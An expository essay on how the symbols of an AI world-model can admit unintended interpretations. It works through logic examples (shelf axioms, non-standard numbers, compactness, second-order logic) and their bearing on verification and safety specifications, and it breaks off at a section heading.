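# Fixing the Intended Meaning of an AI System's World-Model

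## Intended and unintended interpretations

A world-model is the part of an AI system that represents how the world is and how it changes. Engineers write some world-models by hand, as facts and rules in a formal language. Others are learned in training, as patterns of numbers inside a neural network. In both cases, the people who build or use the system want particular parts of the representation to stand for particular things. For example, they may want a name to stand for a certain shelf, or a number for the speed of a certain cart. This assignment is the intended interpretation. Other assignments, called non-standard interpretations, can fit the same rules or data just as well, and it is hard to say what excludes them.

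Logicians met the problem decades before AI researchers did, and their vocabulary is still the clearest way into it.

### Vocabulary, axioms and structures

The vocabulary of a formal language consists of names, which stand for individual things, and predicates, which stand for properties and relations. Sentences combine these with words such as "not", "and", "if" and "every". An axiom is a sentence that a system's designer states as true without deriving it from others. A knowledge base is a set of axioms for a computer to reason from.

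So far, the symbols have no meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives the example "He is killing all of them." Nobody can call this sentence true or false without knowing who "he" is and what "them" refers to. If the speaker adds that "he" is Alfonso Arblaster and "them" refers to the pigeons in his loft, the sentence is either true or false. The added information is an interpretation of the sentence.

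An interpretation of a formal language can be defined exactly. *Datalog*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines it as a triple ⟨D, φ, π⟩. The domain D is a non-empty set of things. φ assigns a thing in D to each name. π assigns to each predicate a function that returns true or false for every thing in D, or for every ordered pair of things if the predicate has two places, and so on. In the textbook's example, a pair of scissors, a telephone and a pencil lie on a table, from left to right. D contains these objects themselves, not words for them. φ assigns the telephone to both *phone* and *telephone*, and the scissors have no name. π makes *left_of* true of three ordered pairs (scissors and telephone, scissors and pencil, telephone and pencil) and false of the other six, so *left_of(phone, pencil)* is true under this interpretation.

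A structure consists of the domain and the relations on it, with each relation labeled by its symbol. A structure satisfies a set of axioms if they are all true in it. A sentence g is a logical consequence of a knowledge base KB, written KB ⊨ g, if g is true in every structure that satisfies KB. Logicians call a structure that satisfies some axioms a "model" of them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, modeling a phenomenon means building a theory that describes it, and a world-model is a model in this second sense. Using "structure" for the logicians' sense avoids confusing the two.

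### Three shelves

Suppose a warehouse has three shelves in a row, and a knowledge base has the names a, b and c and the single predicate *left_of*. It contains four axioms:

1. left_of(a, b)
2. left_of(b, c)
3. For every x, y and z, if left_of(x, y) and left_of(y, z), then left_of(x, z). (Transitivity)
4. For no x is it the case that left_of(x, x). (Irreflexivity)

The designer intends a, b and c to name the left, middle and right shelves, and *left_of* to have its ordinary meaning. All four axioms are true under this interpretation.

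The axioms also hold if a is the right-hand shelf, b the middle one and c the left-hand one, and *left_of* means "is to the right of". Axiom 1 then means that the right-hand shelf is to the right of the middle one, and Axiom 2 means that the middle shelf is to the right of the left-hand one. Both are true. The remaining axioms hold because if one thing is to the right of a second, and the second is to the right of a third, then the first is to the right of the third, and because nothing is to the right of itself.

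For any of the six ways to give three names to three shelves, let *left_of* be true of exactly three pairs: a's shelf with b's, b's with c's, and a's with c's. Axioms 1 and 2 are then true by construction. Transitivity holds because the only chain it applies to runs from a's shelf through b's to c's, and the pair it requires is already included. Irreflexivity holds because no pair contains the same shelf twice. The symmetry between left and right has little to do with this result.

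| a | b | c | Pairs of which *left_of* is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | middle | right | left–middle, middle–right, left–right ("is to the left of") |
| right | middle | left | right–middle, middle–left, right–left ("is to the right of") |
| left | right | middle | left–right, right–middle, left–middle |
| right | left | middle | right–left, left–middle, right–middle |
| middle | left | right | middle–left, left–right, middle–right |
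| middle | right | left | middle–right, right–left, middle–left |

In the last four rows, no everyday word for position matches the relation. It is still a relation, because in logic any set of ordered pairs counts as one. An everyday phrase about something other than position may still match it. For example, if the left shelf holds 10 kilograms, the right shelf 20 and the middle shelf 30, then "holds less than" is the relation that puts the shelves in the order left, right, middle.

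The axioms still rule out most interpretations. Three names can go to three shelves in 27 ways, if one shelf may have several names, and there are 512 sets of ordered pairs to choose from for *left_of*. That makes 13,824 interpretations, of which only six satisfy the axioms. The names must refer to three different shelves. If a and b were the same shelf, for instance, axiom 1 would put that shelf to the left of itself. Once the names are assigned, the axioms also determine which pairs are in the relation. The six interpretations differ in both the names and the relation, so fixing a name or the relation independently of the axioms rules some of them out. If *left_of* has to mean what it means in English, only the designer's interpretation remains. If someone only ties the name a to the left-hand shelf, two remain.

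Adding more axioms of the same sort helps less than one might expect, because a new predicate such as *nearest_door(a)* is as open to reinterpretation as *left_of* was. The philosopher Hilary Putnam based a general argument about how words refer on reinterpretation of this kind.

### What the designer has and the computer lacks

A designer could replace *left_of* with *r17* throughout, and every derivation would still be valid. The English spelling only helps human readers recognize the intended meaning, "left of".

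*Humans' View of Semantics*, in the same textbook, describes how a designer chooses a part of the world to represent, attaches names to individuals and predicates to relations in it, writes axioms that are true under those attachments, and then asks questions. The computer receives nothing before the axioms, because the earlier steps take place in the designer's head, and designers sometimes never write them down. The textbook uses the wiring of a house as an example. Under one rule, something is lit if it is a light, has power coming in and is not faulty. Other rules and facts describe the switches and how the wires connect. A program can use these to work out which lights are on without any information about which physical wire *w0* refers to.

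*The Computer's View of Semantics*, from the same book, explains why deduction is still safe. If every axiom is true under the intended interpretation, then the intended structure is one of the structures that satisfy the axioms. A logical consequence is true in all of those structures, so it is true in the intended one, and nobody has to tell the computer which one that is. For example, a program derives *left_of(a, c)* from the shelf axioms. This is true under the designer's interpretation, where it means that the left-hand shelf is to the left of the right-hand one. It is also true under an interpretation that reverses the names and the relation, where it means that the right-hand shelf is to the right of the left-hand one.

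The sentence "everything is a, b or c" is true in the designer's warehouse, but it does not follow from the axioms, because they are also true of a row of four shelves. Nothing in the computer excludes the larger row, so the right answer to whether everything is a, b or c is "unknown". If an axiom is false, the sentences derived from the axioms are no longer guaranteed to be true. For example, if a worker carries shelf c to the left end of the row, the axiom *left_of(b, c)* becomes false, and so does the derived sentence *left_of(a, c)*.

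Whoever uses the answer must also apply the interpretation under which the designer wrote the axioms. A colleague can learn this interpretation from the documentation, but a robot arm needs software to connect the name c to a place in the room. That connection, called grounding, may not match the one the designer intended. The textbook therefore claims only that computers without perception and the ability to act lack the meanings of their symbols.

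### World-models written by hand and learned from data

A hand-written world-model is a knowledge base like the one for the shelves, but usually far larger. Its designers must choose an ontology, meaning the kinds of things, properties and relations into which the representation divides the world. Different ontologies can describe the same world. For example, pink can be a predicate that is true of pink things, or it can be an individual, a colour, that objects stand in a relation to. A designer who wants finer shades may leave out pink and use coral and salmon instead.

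A formal ontology is a set of axioms that states such a choice and constrains what the vocabulary can mean. The textbook chapter *Ontologies and Knowledge-Based Systems* gives a hypothetical example for maps, in which apartment buildings are buildings, buildings are things that humans construct, a size limit excludes shoeboxes and cities, and no building can be in two distant places at once. Each axiom rules out some unintended interpretations of "apartment building". But the definitions use more primitive relations, and the most primitive have no definition, so people rely on comments in ordinary language to explain them.

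Learned world-models have no designer who chose the symbols one by one. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write such a system as

p_θ(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t).

Given the present state s_t and an action a_t, the world-model yields probabilities for the next state, the next observation and the reward. The observations o are sensor data, such as camera frames, and θ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. When the observations do not reveal the whole state of the world, s_t consists of latent variables, which the sensors do not measure and the network has to infer from the history of observations and actions.

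Researchers do not agree on what a world-model is for. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes people who want it mainly for understanding, with the entities and mechanisms of a situation represented explicitly, from people who want it mainly for prediction. This difference matters a great deal for what the variables mean, because training for prediction favours latent variables that predict well but includes no step that ties a particular variable to a particular quantity, such as the speed of a cart. If the network has an ontology that people would recognise, someone has to find and label it afterwards.

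### Three kinds of failure

Some unintended interpretations have the wrong shape. The four shelf axioms are true of a row of four shelves, and also of the whole numbers, with 1, 2 and 3 for a, b and c and "is less than" for *left_of*. Two structures are isomorphic if their objects can be paired one to one so that every relation and function is preserved. Neither of these structures is isomorphic to the designer's row of three, because both have too many objects. Adding an axiom that everything is a, b or c rules out both. Arithmetic is harder to repair, since its usual axioms are also true of structures that contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and the rest.

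*Wrong attachment.* With the extra axiom, every structure that satisfies the shelf axioms is isomorphic to the designer's row. The axioms still allow all six readings in the table, along with readings that have nothing to do with shelves, such as three days of the week in order. The unintended readings have the right structure but attach the names to the wrong things. No sentence in the vocabulary distinguishes them from the intended one, because the same sentences are true in isomorphic structures.

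*Wrong use.* A component of a learned system may have a label because engineers built it for a certain job, or because a researcher found that its activity goes along with a certain quantity. The system may nonetheless use the component for something else, or hardly use it at all. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, looked for a discrepancy of this sort in three learned systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. They ran them on simple simulated control tasks, one of which is to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart. Each system has an encoder, which turns observations into a latent state, and a dynamics component f̂, which predicts the next latent state. Write f for the true dynamics of the environment and r for the map from the environment's true state to the latent state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call the world-model faithful if

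f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state s and action a, and if r never sends two different states to the same latent state. In words, predicting inside the network has to give the same result as letting the world move and then encoding what happened, and no information about the state may get lost.

None of the systems solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. In the cart task, predictions from camera images diverged from the real trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training on a specific task permits shortcuts, or that the parts of the network that choose and evaluate actions also hold predictive information and compensate for the dynamics component. LeWM plans directly with its dynamics component,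 so those parts cannot compensate for its errors, and its predictions were too poor to earn high reward.

Some of this is inaccuracy, which is different from having the wrong meaning, and the compensation is a conjecture. Still, if a system can succeed while its "dynamics" component predicts badly, there is good reason not to infer what a component does from its name. The definition of faithfulness also allows any one-to-one map r, including one that scrambles position and speed across all the latent variables. It tests only structure, so a system could score perfectly and still have its labels on the wrong variables.

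These failures matter most when someone writes a goal or a safety rule in the world-model's own terms. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose AI systems that come with quantitative guarantees, ideally proofs, that they meet a safety specification. The specification is a formula in the world-model's terms, and the guarantee holds relative to that model. For example, a warehouse rule might say that solvent may go only on shelf c, when the robot's software has attached the shelf names in reverse. The proof is valid and the shelf axioms are true under the robot's reading, but the solvent goes on the left-hand shelf, which is the wrong one. Dalrymple and colleagues want world-models that people can understand and audit, partly so that people can trust them, and they rank a trained black-box simulator near the bottom of their scale. De Blanc (2011), in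 *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already described a difficulty with this preference. A programmer can assign values to states by hand only in an ontology the programmer can read. Programmers can normally read an ontology they designed, but it is far from certain that they can read one the system learned. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* also points out that the builders of a diamond-making agent could know precisely what a diamond is and still have no idea where diamonds are in the agent's representation of the world.

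## What proofs show about first-order logic

The shelf axioms are written in first-order logic, which engineers also use to describe software and prove it correct. Its variables range over individual objects, so "every" and "some" always mean every object or some object in the domain. The dialogue *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* illustrates this with a room of kittens. "Every kitten adores some other kitten" is a first-order sentence, but "There is no collection of kittens in which every member has another member that adores it" is not, because it quantifies over collections of kittens.

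Mathematicians can prove that the restriction makes no difference to a row of three shelves but a large difference to anything that is infinite, or finite with no stated limit on its size.

### Extra numbers

The usual first-order axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are those of Peano arithmetic. Every number has a successor, 0 is not a successor, and different numbers have different successors. Further axioms govern addition, multiplication and "less than". The rest are induction axioms, one for each formula Φ(x) in the vocabulary:

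If Φ(0), and if Φ(x) implies Φ(x + 1) for every x, then Φ(n) for every n.

Induction excludes many unwanted structures. Suppose someone adds a loop of three objects to the ordinary numbers, where B is the successor of A, C is the successor of B, and A is the successor of C. Each object in the loop equals itself plus 3. Let Φ(x) be "x is not equal to x + 3". This is true of 0, because 0 is not a successor. If it is true of x, it is true of x + 1, because different numbers have different successors. By induction it is true of every number, so the loop cannot exist. The same argument works for loops of any length.

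It does not work for every kind of extra number because of the compactness theorem. By this theorem, if every finite subset of a set of first-order sentences is true in some structure, then some structure makes the whole set true. LibreTexts' *Compactness* proves this from two facts. A first-order sentence has a proof from given axioms exactly when it is a logical consequence of them, and every proof is finite. Suppose no structure satisfies the whole set. Then a contradiction follows from the set, so it has a proof from the set. That proof uses only finitely many sentences from the set, so those sentences cannot all be true together.

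Lecture notes from MCMP, the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, use the theorem to construct a structure for arithmetic that is not isomorphic to the ordinary numbers:

1. Add a new name c to the vocabulary, and add the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on, one for each ordinary number.
2. Take any finite subset of the enlarged set of axioms. It contains only finitely many of the new ones, so there is a largest number n in them. The ordinary numbers satisfy this subset if c stands for n + 1.
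3. Since this works for every finite subset, compactness yields one structure that satisfies all the axioms at once.

In that structure, c names an object greater than 0, 1, and every other ordinary number. Deleting the name c from the vocabulary does not remove the object. Adding more axioms, even every true first-order sentence of arithmetic, would not rule out such an object, because step 2 uses only the fact that the axioms are true of the ordinary numbers.

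The extra number c has successors c + 1, c + 2 and so on. It also has predecessors c − 1, c − 2 and so on, because every number except 0 is a successor. None of these is an ordinary number, so c is on a chain of extra numbers that runs endlessly in both directions, like the integers. The number c + c is larger than c + n for every ordinary n, so it is on a later chain. Half of c, rounded down if necessary, is on an earlier one. Between any two chains there is a third, which contains the average of a number from each. The Open Logic Project's *Models of PA* explains that the chains therefore have the same kind of order as the rational numbers, with no first chain, no last one, and no two next to each other.

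This also explains why induction fails to remove them. Each induction axiom covers one formula, and no formula in the language of arithmetic is true of the ordinary numbers and nothing else. If there were such a formula, it would be true of 0, and of x + 1 whenever it was true of x. Its induction axiom would then make it true of c as well, which is a contradiction. Baez and Weiss also point out in *A Conversation about Nonstandard Models of Peano Arithmetic* that no such formula exists.

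### Structures of the wrong size

Another pair of theorems concerns size. Leopold Löwenheim published the first version in 1915 and Thoralf Skolem extended it in 1920, according to nLab's *Löwenheim-Skolem theorem*. Suber's *The Löwenheim-Skolem Theorem* states the downward theorem, that any first-order theory true in some structure is true in one with a countable domain, meaning one whose objects can be listed first, second, third and so on, possibly without end. This assumes that the vocabulary is itself countable. The upward theorem is that a theory true in an infinite structure is also true in structures of every larger infinite size. The main step in its proof uses compactness. The proof adds as many new names as desired, with axioms that make them all stand for different things. Every finite subset of the enlarged theory is still satisfiable, so the whole theory is too.

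A theory is categorical if all its structures are isomorphic. Any first-order theory with an infinite structure also has larger ones, and structures of different sizes cannot be isomorphic, so no such theory is categorical.

Skolem applied the downward theorem to set theory. The axioms of set theory imply that some sets are uncountable, so no list contains all their members. Yet if the axioms are true in any structure, they are true in a countable one, where everything fits on a list. The paradox is only apparent, because inside the countable structure "X is uncountable" means only that the structure contains no list of X's members, and a list may exist outside it. In 1922 Skolem concluded that "axiomatising set theory leads to a relativity of set-theoretic notions", in the English wording of *Skolem*, an essay for the paradox's centenary. Hilary Putnam later used these theorems in an argument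 about reference.

Gaifman points out in *Non-Standard Models in a Broader Perspective* that Skolem drew a different lesson from arithmetic than from set theory. Skolem doubted that anything was absolutely uncountable, and the countable models of set theory made that doubt easier to maintain. But he did not doubt the ordinary numbers. His 1934 paper proved that some non-standard structures satisfy every first-order truth of arithmetic, and its title presented this as the impossibility of characterizing the number sequence. An unintended structure can thus support existing doubts about the intended one, but where nobody doubts the intended structure, it shows a weakness in the axioms. A designer who uses numbers to count seconds normally has no doubts about the intended structure.

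### Reachable in finitely many steps

Suppose a warehouse world-model has a predicate *next(x, y)*, true when a robot can go from location x to location y in one move. "The robot can get from x to y in three moves" is easy to write as "there are locations u and v such that next(x, u), next(u, v) and next(v, y)". The designer also wants a predicate *reach(x, y)*, true when the robot can get from x to y in some finite number of moves. First-order axioms cannot guarantee this meaning if they allow arbitrarily long routes.

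The proof uses compactness again. It starts with any axioms intended to give *reach* its meaning, then adds the names a and b, the axiom reach(a, b), and an endless list of further axioms: b is not 0 moves from a, b is not 1 move from a, and so on. Any finite selection from these axioms rules out routes only up to some length n, so a corridor in which a and b are n + 1 moves apart satisfies it. By compactness, some structure satisfies all the axioms, and in that structure reach(a, b) is true although no finite series of moves leads from a to b.

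A similar argument applies to finiteness. Pierce notes in *The Compactness Theorem* that if a set of sentences is true in arbitrarily large finite structures, it is also true in an infinite one. The proof adds the sentences "there are at least two things", "there are at least three things" and so on. A large enough finite structure satisfies the original set with any finite number of these additions, so by compactness some structure satisfies them all, and it must be infinite. An axiom can limit the warehouse to 40 robots, but no set of first-order axioms can require the number of robots to be finite without setting a maximum.

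Programmers run into this gap when they define what it means for one item in a linked list to lead to another. A linked list stores data in items that each contain the address of the next. The natural definition is that x leads to y if x is y, or if x points to some item u and u leads to y. Elad, Murali and Shoham (2025), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, describe a structure that satisfies this definition but doesn't match its intended meaning. Item a begins an endless chain that never reaches item c, yet every item in the chain counts as leading to c because the next one does. Item c points to another item, b, but nothing in the chain counts as leading to b.

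In a real computer's memory, if a leads to c and c points to a new item b, then a leads to b. This is false in the structure, so no program can prove it just by expanding the definition, however many times. One use of induction is enough to prove it. Elad and colleagues searched for structures of this kind in an existing set of test problems. Their tool found such a structure for 89 of the 96 problems that require induction and ran out of time on the other seven.

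### The pump that stops too late

Suppose a world-model uses the natural numbers as times, with all the Peano axioms, and has a predicate *running(t)*, which is true when a certain pump is running at time t. The designer adds the axiom "the pump stops at some time and stays off afterwards". The world-model does not imply any specific time by which the pump must have stopped.

We can now add running(0), running(1), running(2) and so on without end. Any finite part of the enlarged set is true of an ordinary pump that stops after the last time mentioned, so by compactness some structure satisfies the whole set. In that structure the pump runs at every ordinary moment and stops only at a non-standard one, so the axiom is true even though an engineer waiting beside the pump would never see it stop.

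The induction axiom for *running(t)* is that if the pump runs at time 0, and running at one moment always implies running at the next, then the pump runs at every moment. It is also true in this structure, because its second condition is false. The pump is off at some non-standard time c, although it was running at c − 1.

The problem arises only when an axiom says that the pump stops "at some time" without giving a deadline. The Peano axioms imply that the only numbers below 600 are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 599. If we add the axiom "the pump stops before time 600", the pump stops at an ordinary time in every structure that satisfies the axioms.

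### Consequences for proof and search

As with the shelves, deduction from true axioms yields only true conclusions, so whatever a program proves about the pump is true in ordinary time.

Some true sentences, however, have no proof. The dialogue *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* explains which ones using a Turing machine, a simple mathematical description of a computer. If the machine halts at step 97, there is a proof in first-order arithmetic that it halts, since 97 exists in every structure that satisfies the axioms. If the machine never halts, there may still be a structure in which it halts at a non-standard step. In that case, "it runs for ever" does not follow from the axioms, so it has no proof. Many safety requirements have the same form, such as "the valve never opens" or "two robots never enter the same aisle", so they can also be true but have no proof.

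Other programs search for a structure in which given sentences are true. Software verifiers do this to look for errors, combining the description of a system with the negation of a desired property. Any structure that satisfies both is a counterexample. *An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack* (Elad, Padon and Shoham, 2023) uses an invented device, the Echo Machine, to explain what can go wrong. In its first round the machine reads a value and echoes it. In later rounds it may repeat a value it has echoed before, so all the values it echoes should be the same.

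The axioms describe the rounds as an ordered sequence with a first member, because the standard solvers get stuck when the rounds are the natural numbers themselves. They also require that any value the machine echoes after the first round is one it echoed in an earlier round. If only finitely many rounds precede each round, every echoed value traces back to the first. But the axioms also allow a first round followed by rounds ordered like the integers up to 0 (…, −2, −1, 0). Each of these later rounds repeats the value of the round before, and no round introduced it. Nothing has yet happened in the first round, so the machine may read and echo a different value there, in which case it has echoed two values and the property fails.

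One more axiom removes this structure: if the machine ever echoes a value, there is a first round in which it does so. Elad and colleagues built a tool that finds infinite counterexamples by describing the repeating part with formulas about integers. It succeeded on all 21 of their test problems, including five versions of Paxos, a widely used protocol that lets a group of computers agree on a value. The established solvers Z3, cvc5 and Vampire failed on all 21. The researchers chose problems that have infinite counterexamples, so the result doesn't show how common such counterexamples are, but they do arise in descriptions of real systems.

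*Axe ’Em* (Elad and Shoham, 2024) automated the repair. Its program finds the endless part of the unintended structure, constructs a formula that picks it out, and adds the induction axiom for that formula. This was enough to finish verifying 20 examples from similar areas. The added axioms exclude only the structures that blocked the particular proof. They do not single out the ordinary numbers, which would be impossible.

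An unintended structure could do more harm in planning than in verification, where it produces a false alarm that someone has to take time to recognize. Suppose a planner accepts any plan for which it can find a structure that makes the axioms and the goal true. If the goal is "the pump stops at some time", the planner could accept a plan under which the real pump never stops. Most current solvers would not make this mistake, but only because they cannot represent infinite structures, so they stop without an answer or run forever.

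### Finite structures

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox* notes that first-order logic can precisely express a specific finite size, such as "has seventeen members". If a structure has finitely many objects and the vocabulary has finitely many symbols, one first-order sentence describes the structure completely, up to isomorphism.

For the three shelves, the sentence begins "there are x, y and z such that", and the rest consists of four parts joined by "and":

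- x, y and z are all different: x ≠ y, x ≠ z, y ≠ z.
- Nothing else exists: for every w, w = x or w = y or w = z.
- The names refer to them in order: a = x, b = y, c = z.
- For each of the nine ordered pairs, *left_of* is either true or false: true of (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z), and false of the other six.

If a structure satisfies this sentence, we can pair its x with the designer's left-hand shelf, its y with the middle one and its z with the right-hand one. The first two parts of the sentence ensure that this pairs every object with exactly one shelf. The third part ensures that the pairing preserves the names, and the fourth ensures that it preserves the relation, so the two structures are isomorphic.

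The same method works for any finite structure. With n objects, a predicate with k places requires n^k clauses, each stating whether the predicate is true of a particular sequence of k objects, and a function symbol with k places requires n^k equations. The sentence can become very long, because a single two-place predicate on 1,000 locations requires a million clauses. In practice, a few general axioms often fix the structure just as well, as the four shelf axioms do once "everything is a, b or c" is added.

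Many engineered systems fit within a known limit. A 64-bit clock that counts nanoseconds does not run out for 584 years, so a designer can put an upper limit on the time without losing anything useful. A system of unknown size is harder to handle. *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic* (2024) points out that a property can hold in every finite instance of a system and fail in an infinite instance that the axioms do not exclude. Restricting first-order logic to finite structures would rule out the infinite instances, but Elad and Shoham note that the restricted logic has no complete proof system.

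When the domain is bounded, the axioms can determine everything about the structure. They still do not determine what the symbols refer to in the world, and a more expressive language would not help. Even the complete sentence is true under all six readings in the shelf table.

### What makes the standard numbers standard

It remains to explain how anyone manages to mean the ordinary numbers when the domain is unbounded. Gaifman's answer starts from the fact that they are the smallest structure for arithmetic. Every other structure that satisfies the axioms begins with a copy of them, so a non-standard structure contains a proper initial segment that includes 0 and is closed under adding 1. Induction rules out all such segments, but the first-order axioms rule out only those that their own vocabulary can describe.

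Gaifman therefore treats induction as an open-ended commitment that applies to every non-vague predicate in any language, including languages not yet invented. Vague predicates such as "is a small number" must be excluded. Zero is small, and adding 1 to a small number never seems to make it large, so induction would imply that every number is small. Another option is to apply induction to all sets of numbers at once, as second-order logic does. Gaifman finds this unsatisfactory because it explains a clear idea using a much less clear one, the totality of all sets of numbers.

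Baez is less sure that the idea of the standard natural numbers is clear. For any sentence that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, some structures satisfying the axioms make it true and others make it false, and the axioms do not determine which of these structures are "the" numbers. Weiss replies that the existence of non-standard structures and the uniqueness of the standard one are both theorems of set theory, formal or informal, so it would be odd to believe the first and doubt the second. Weiss adds that anyone who finds "formula" and "proof" clear enough to use already relies on some grasp of the natural numbers. Gaifman similarly argues that a sceptic who asks what makes "number" refer to the standard structure is already using the distinction between standard and non-standard that the question is supposed to undermine.

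These replies are a convincing defence of people who already understand numbers, but they do much less for a knowledge base. Suppose a designer adopts Gaifman's commitment and adds a new predicate, *ordinary(t)*, meant to be true of 0, 1, 2 and so on and of nothing else. The designer adds the axioms that 0 is ordinary and that t + 1 is ordinary whenever t is, and extends induction to the new predicate. Together these imply that every time is ordinary. But they still allow the non-standard structures, because in each of them *ordinary* can be true of everything, including c. The compactness theorem applies to the larger language just as it did to the smaller one (lecture notes, MIT OpenCourseWare). The new predicate excludes the extra numbers only if it already has its intended meaning, which the axioms cannot give it.

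## What stronger logics fix and what they cost

First-order induction is an endless list of axioms, one for each formula, and the extra numbers survive it because no formula is true of the ordinary numbers alone. Second-order logic, which Gottlob Frege introduced in 1879, replaces the list with a single axiom. Besides the variables x, y and z for individual objects, it has variables X, Y and Z for sets of objects and for relations between them. "Every X" means every set of objects in the domain, including sets that no formula describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) gives the induction axiom in this form, with y + 1 for the successor of y:

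∀X([X(0) ∧ ∀y(X(y) → X(y + 1))] → ∀y X(y)).

In words, if a set contains 0, and contains y + 1 whenever it contains y, then it contains every number.

This excludes the extra number c. In any structure that has c, the objects 0, 1, 2 and so on form a set that contains 0 and is closed under adding 1 but leaves out c, so the axiom is false there. If a world-model's times obey this axiom, a pump that "stops at some time" stops at an ordinary time.

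The same device gives *reach* its intended meaning. Define reach(x, y) as

∀X([X(x) ∧ ∀u∀v((X(u) ∧ next(u, v)) → X(v))] → X(y)).

This means y is in every set that contains x and that no single move leads out of. The locations a robot can get to from x in finitely many moves form such a set, so y must be one of them.

### Dedekind's proof

Richard Dedekind showed in 1888 that second-order axioms determine the natural numbers up to isomorphism. Three axioms are enough: 0 is not a successor, different numbers have different successors, and induction holds for every set of numbers. Addition and multiplication don't need separate axioms because they can be defined from the successor function s. For example, addition is the only operation that satisfies x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y) for all x and y.

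Suppose two structures satisfy the axioms, one with numbers N, zero 0 and successor function s, and the other with N′, 0′ and s′. In *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux*, Väänänen (2026) obtains the isomorphism between them from an intersection of relations.

1. Call a relation between N and N′ closed if it pairs 0 with 0′ and if, whenever it pairs x with y, it also pairs s(x) with s′(y). At least one closed relation exists, namely the one that pairs everything with everything.
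2. Let F pair x with y exactly when every closed relation does. F is itself closed, and it is the smallest closed relation, so removing any pairs from it leaves a relation that is not closed.
3. Every x in N has a partner. The partner of 0 is 0′, and if x has a partner y, then s(x) has the partner s′(y). By induction, this covers all of N.
4. No x has two partners. Suppose 0 had a partner z besides 0′. We could remove the pair (0, z) and still have a closed relation, because 0 is not a successor and so nothing requires that pair. This contradicts step 2. Next, suppose x has only the partner y, but s(x) has a partner z other than s′(y). Only x has the successor s(x), only y is its partner, and z is not the successor of y. Nothing requires the pair (s(x), z) either, so we could remove it, which is again a contradiction. By induction, every x has exactly one partner.
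5. The same argument in the other direction shows that every y in N′ has exactly one partner in N. F therefore pairs the two sets of numbers one to one and preserves zero and successor, so the structures are isomorphic.

Steps 3 to 5 apply induction to sets such as "the numbers that have a partner", which can be described only by referring to both structures. First-order induction covers only formulas in one structure's own vocabulary, so it cannot rule out an N′ that contains the extra number c, which has no partner in the ordinary numbers.

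Ernst Zermelo proved a similar but weaker result for set theory in 1930. The usual axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, include two infinite lists of axioms, and Zermelo's version replaces each list with one second-order axiom. The intended structure is built in stages, starting with the empty stage V₀. Each stage V_α is followed by V_{α+1}, which contains all the subsets of V_α. The stages continue past every finite number, and whenever a series of stages has no last member, the next stage collects everything in them. Zermelo showed that every structure that satisfies the second-order axioms is isomorphic to some V_κ, where κ is an inaccessible size, meaning roughly one too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations. Any two of these structures can therefore differ only in height, that is, in how far their stages continue, and one is always a copy of the other or of an initial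 part of it.

Many questions about sets concern only the early stages, so all these structures agree on them. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) mentions the best-known case, the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. ZFC neither proves nor refutes it. The second-order axioms imply either the hypothesis or its negation, but nobody knows which.

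### What second-order logic gives up

In first-order logic, a program that lists all possible proofs eventually reaches every consequence of the axioms, although it may run forever on a sentence that is not a consequence. Second-order logic has no such program. Suppose a proof system had proofs that a computer could check, and proved exactly the consequences of second-order arithmetic. All structures that satisfy second-order arithmetic are isomorphic, so for any sentence of arithmetic, either it or its negation is a consequence. A program could therefore list proofs until it reached a proof of one or the other. But "machine M eventually halts" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, so the program could determine whether any machine halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

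Second-order logic still has sound rules of proof, and computers can check proofs that use them, but the rules cannot derive every consequence. This particularly affects verification, because a second-order property can follow from the premises and yet have neither a proof nor a counterexample for a tool to find.

Compactness fails too. If times obey the second-order axioms, every finite part of the earlier set of axioms about the pump is still true in some structure, but the whole set, which requires the pump to run at every ordinary time and yet stop, is true in none. Any other logic that excludes the extra numbers must also lack compactness. Button (2018) points out in *Mathematical internal realism* that the construction of extra numbers needs only compactness, which holds in every logic that has a sound and complete system of finite proofs.

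The meaning of some second-order sentences also depends on unsolved questions about sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one that uses only logical vocabulary and is true in some structure if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true. W. V. Quine called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing" for reasons like this.

Per Lindström proved in 1969 that no logic strictly more expressive than first-order logic has both compactness and the downward Löwenheim–Skolem property, which here means that a sentence true in some structure is true in a countable one. Under mild conditions, the result still holds with a complete proof system in place of compactness.

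The proof assumes that a logic has both properties and contains a sentence φ with no first-order equivalent. For every n, there are then two structures, one where φ is true and one where it is false, that can be matched for n rounds. In each round someone picks an object from either structure, and the other structure has a partner for it that preserves all the relations among the objects chosen so far. Compactness yields a single pair of structures in which the matching can go on forever, and the Löwenheim–Skolem property makes both countable. Their objects can therefore be listed, and the matching can go through both lists until every object has a partner, so the two structures are isomorphic. But φ is true in one and false in the other, which is impossible because Lindström's definition of a logic requires the same sentences to be true in isomorphic structures.

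A logic can be stronger than first-order logic and keep one of the two properties. Väänänen's example adds the quantifier "there are uncountably many" to first-order logic. The resulting logic has a complete proof system, due to Jerome Keisler, and is compact for countable vocabularies, but some of its sentences are true only in uncountable structures. It would not help with the pump, because a compact logic still allows the extra times.

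### Henkin's reading of the same axioms

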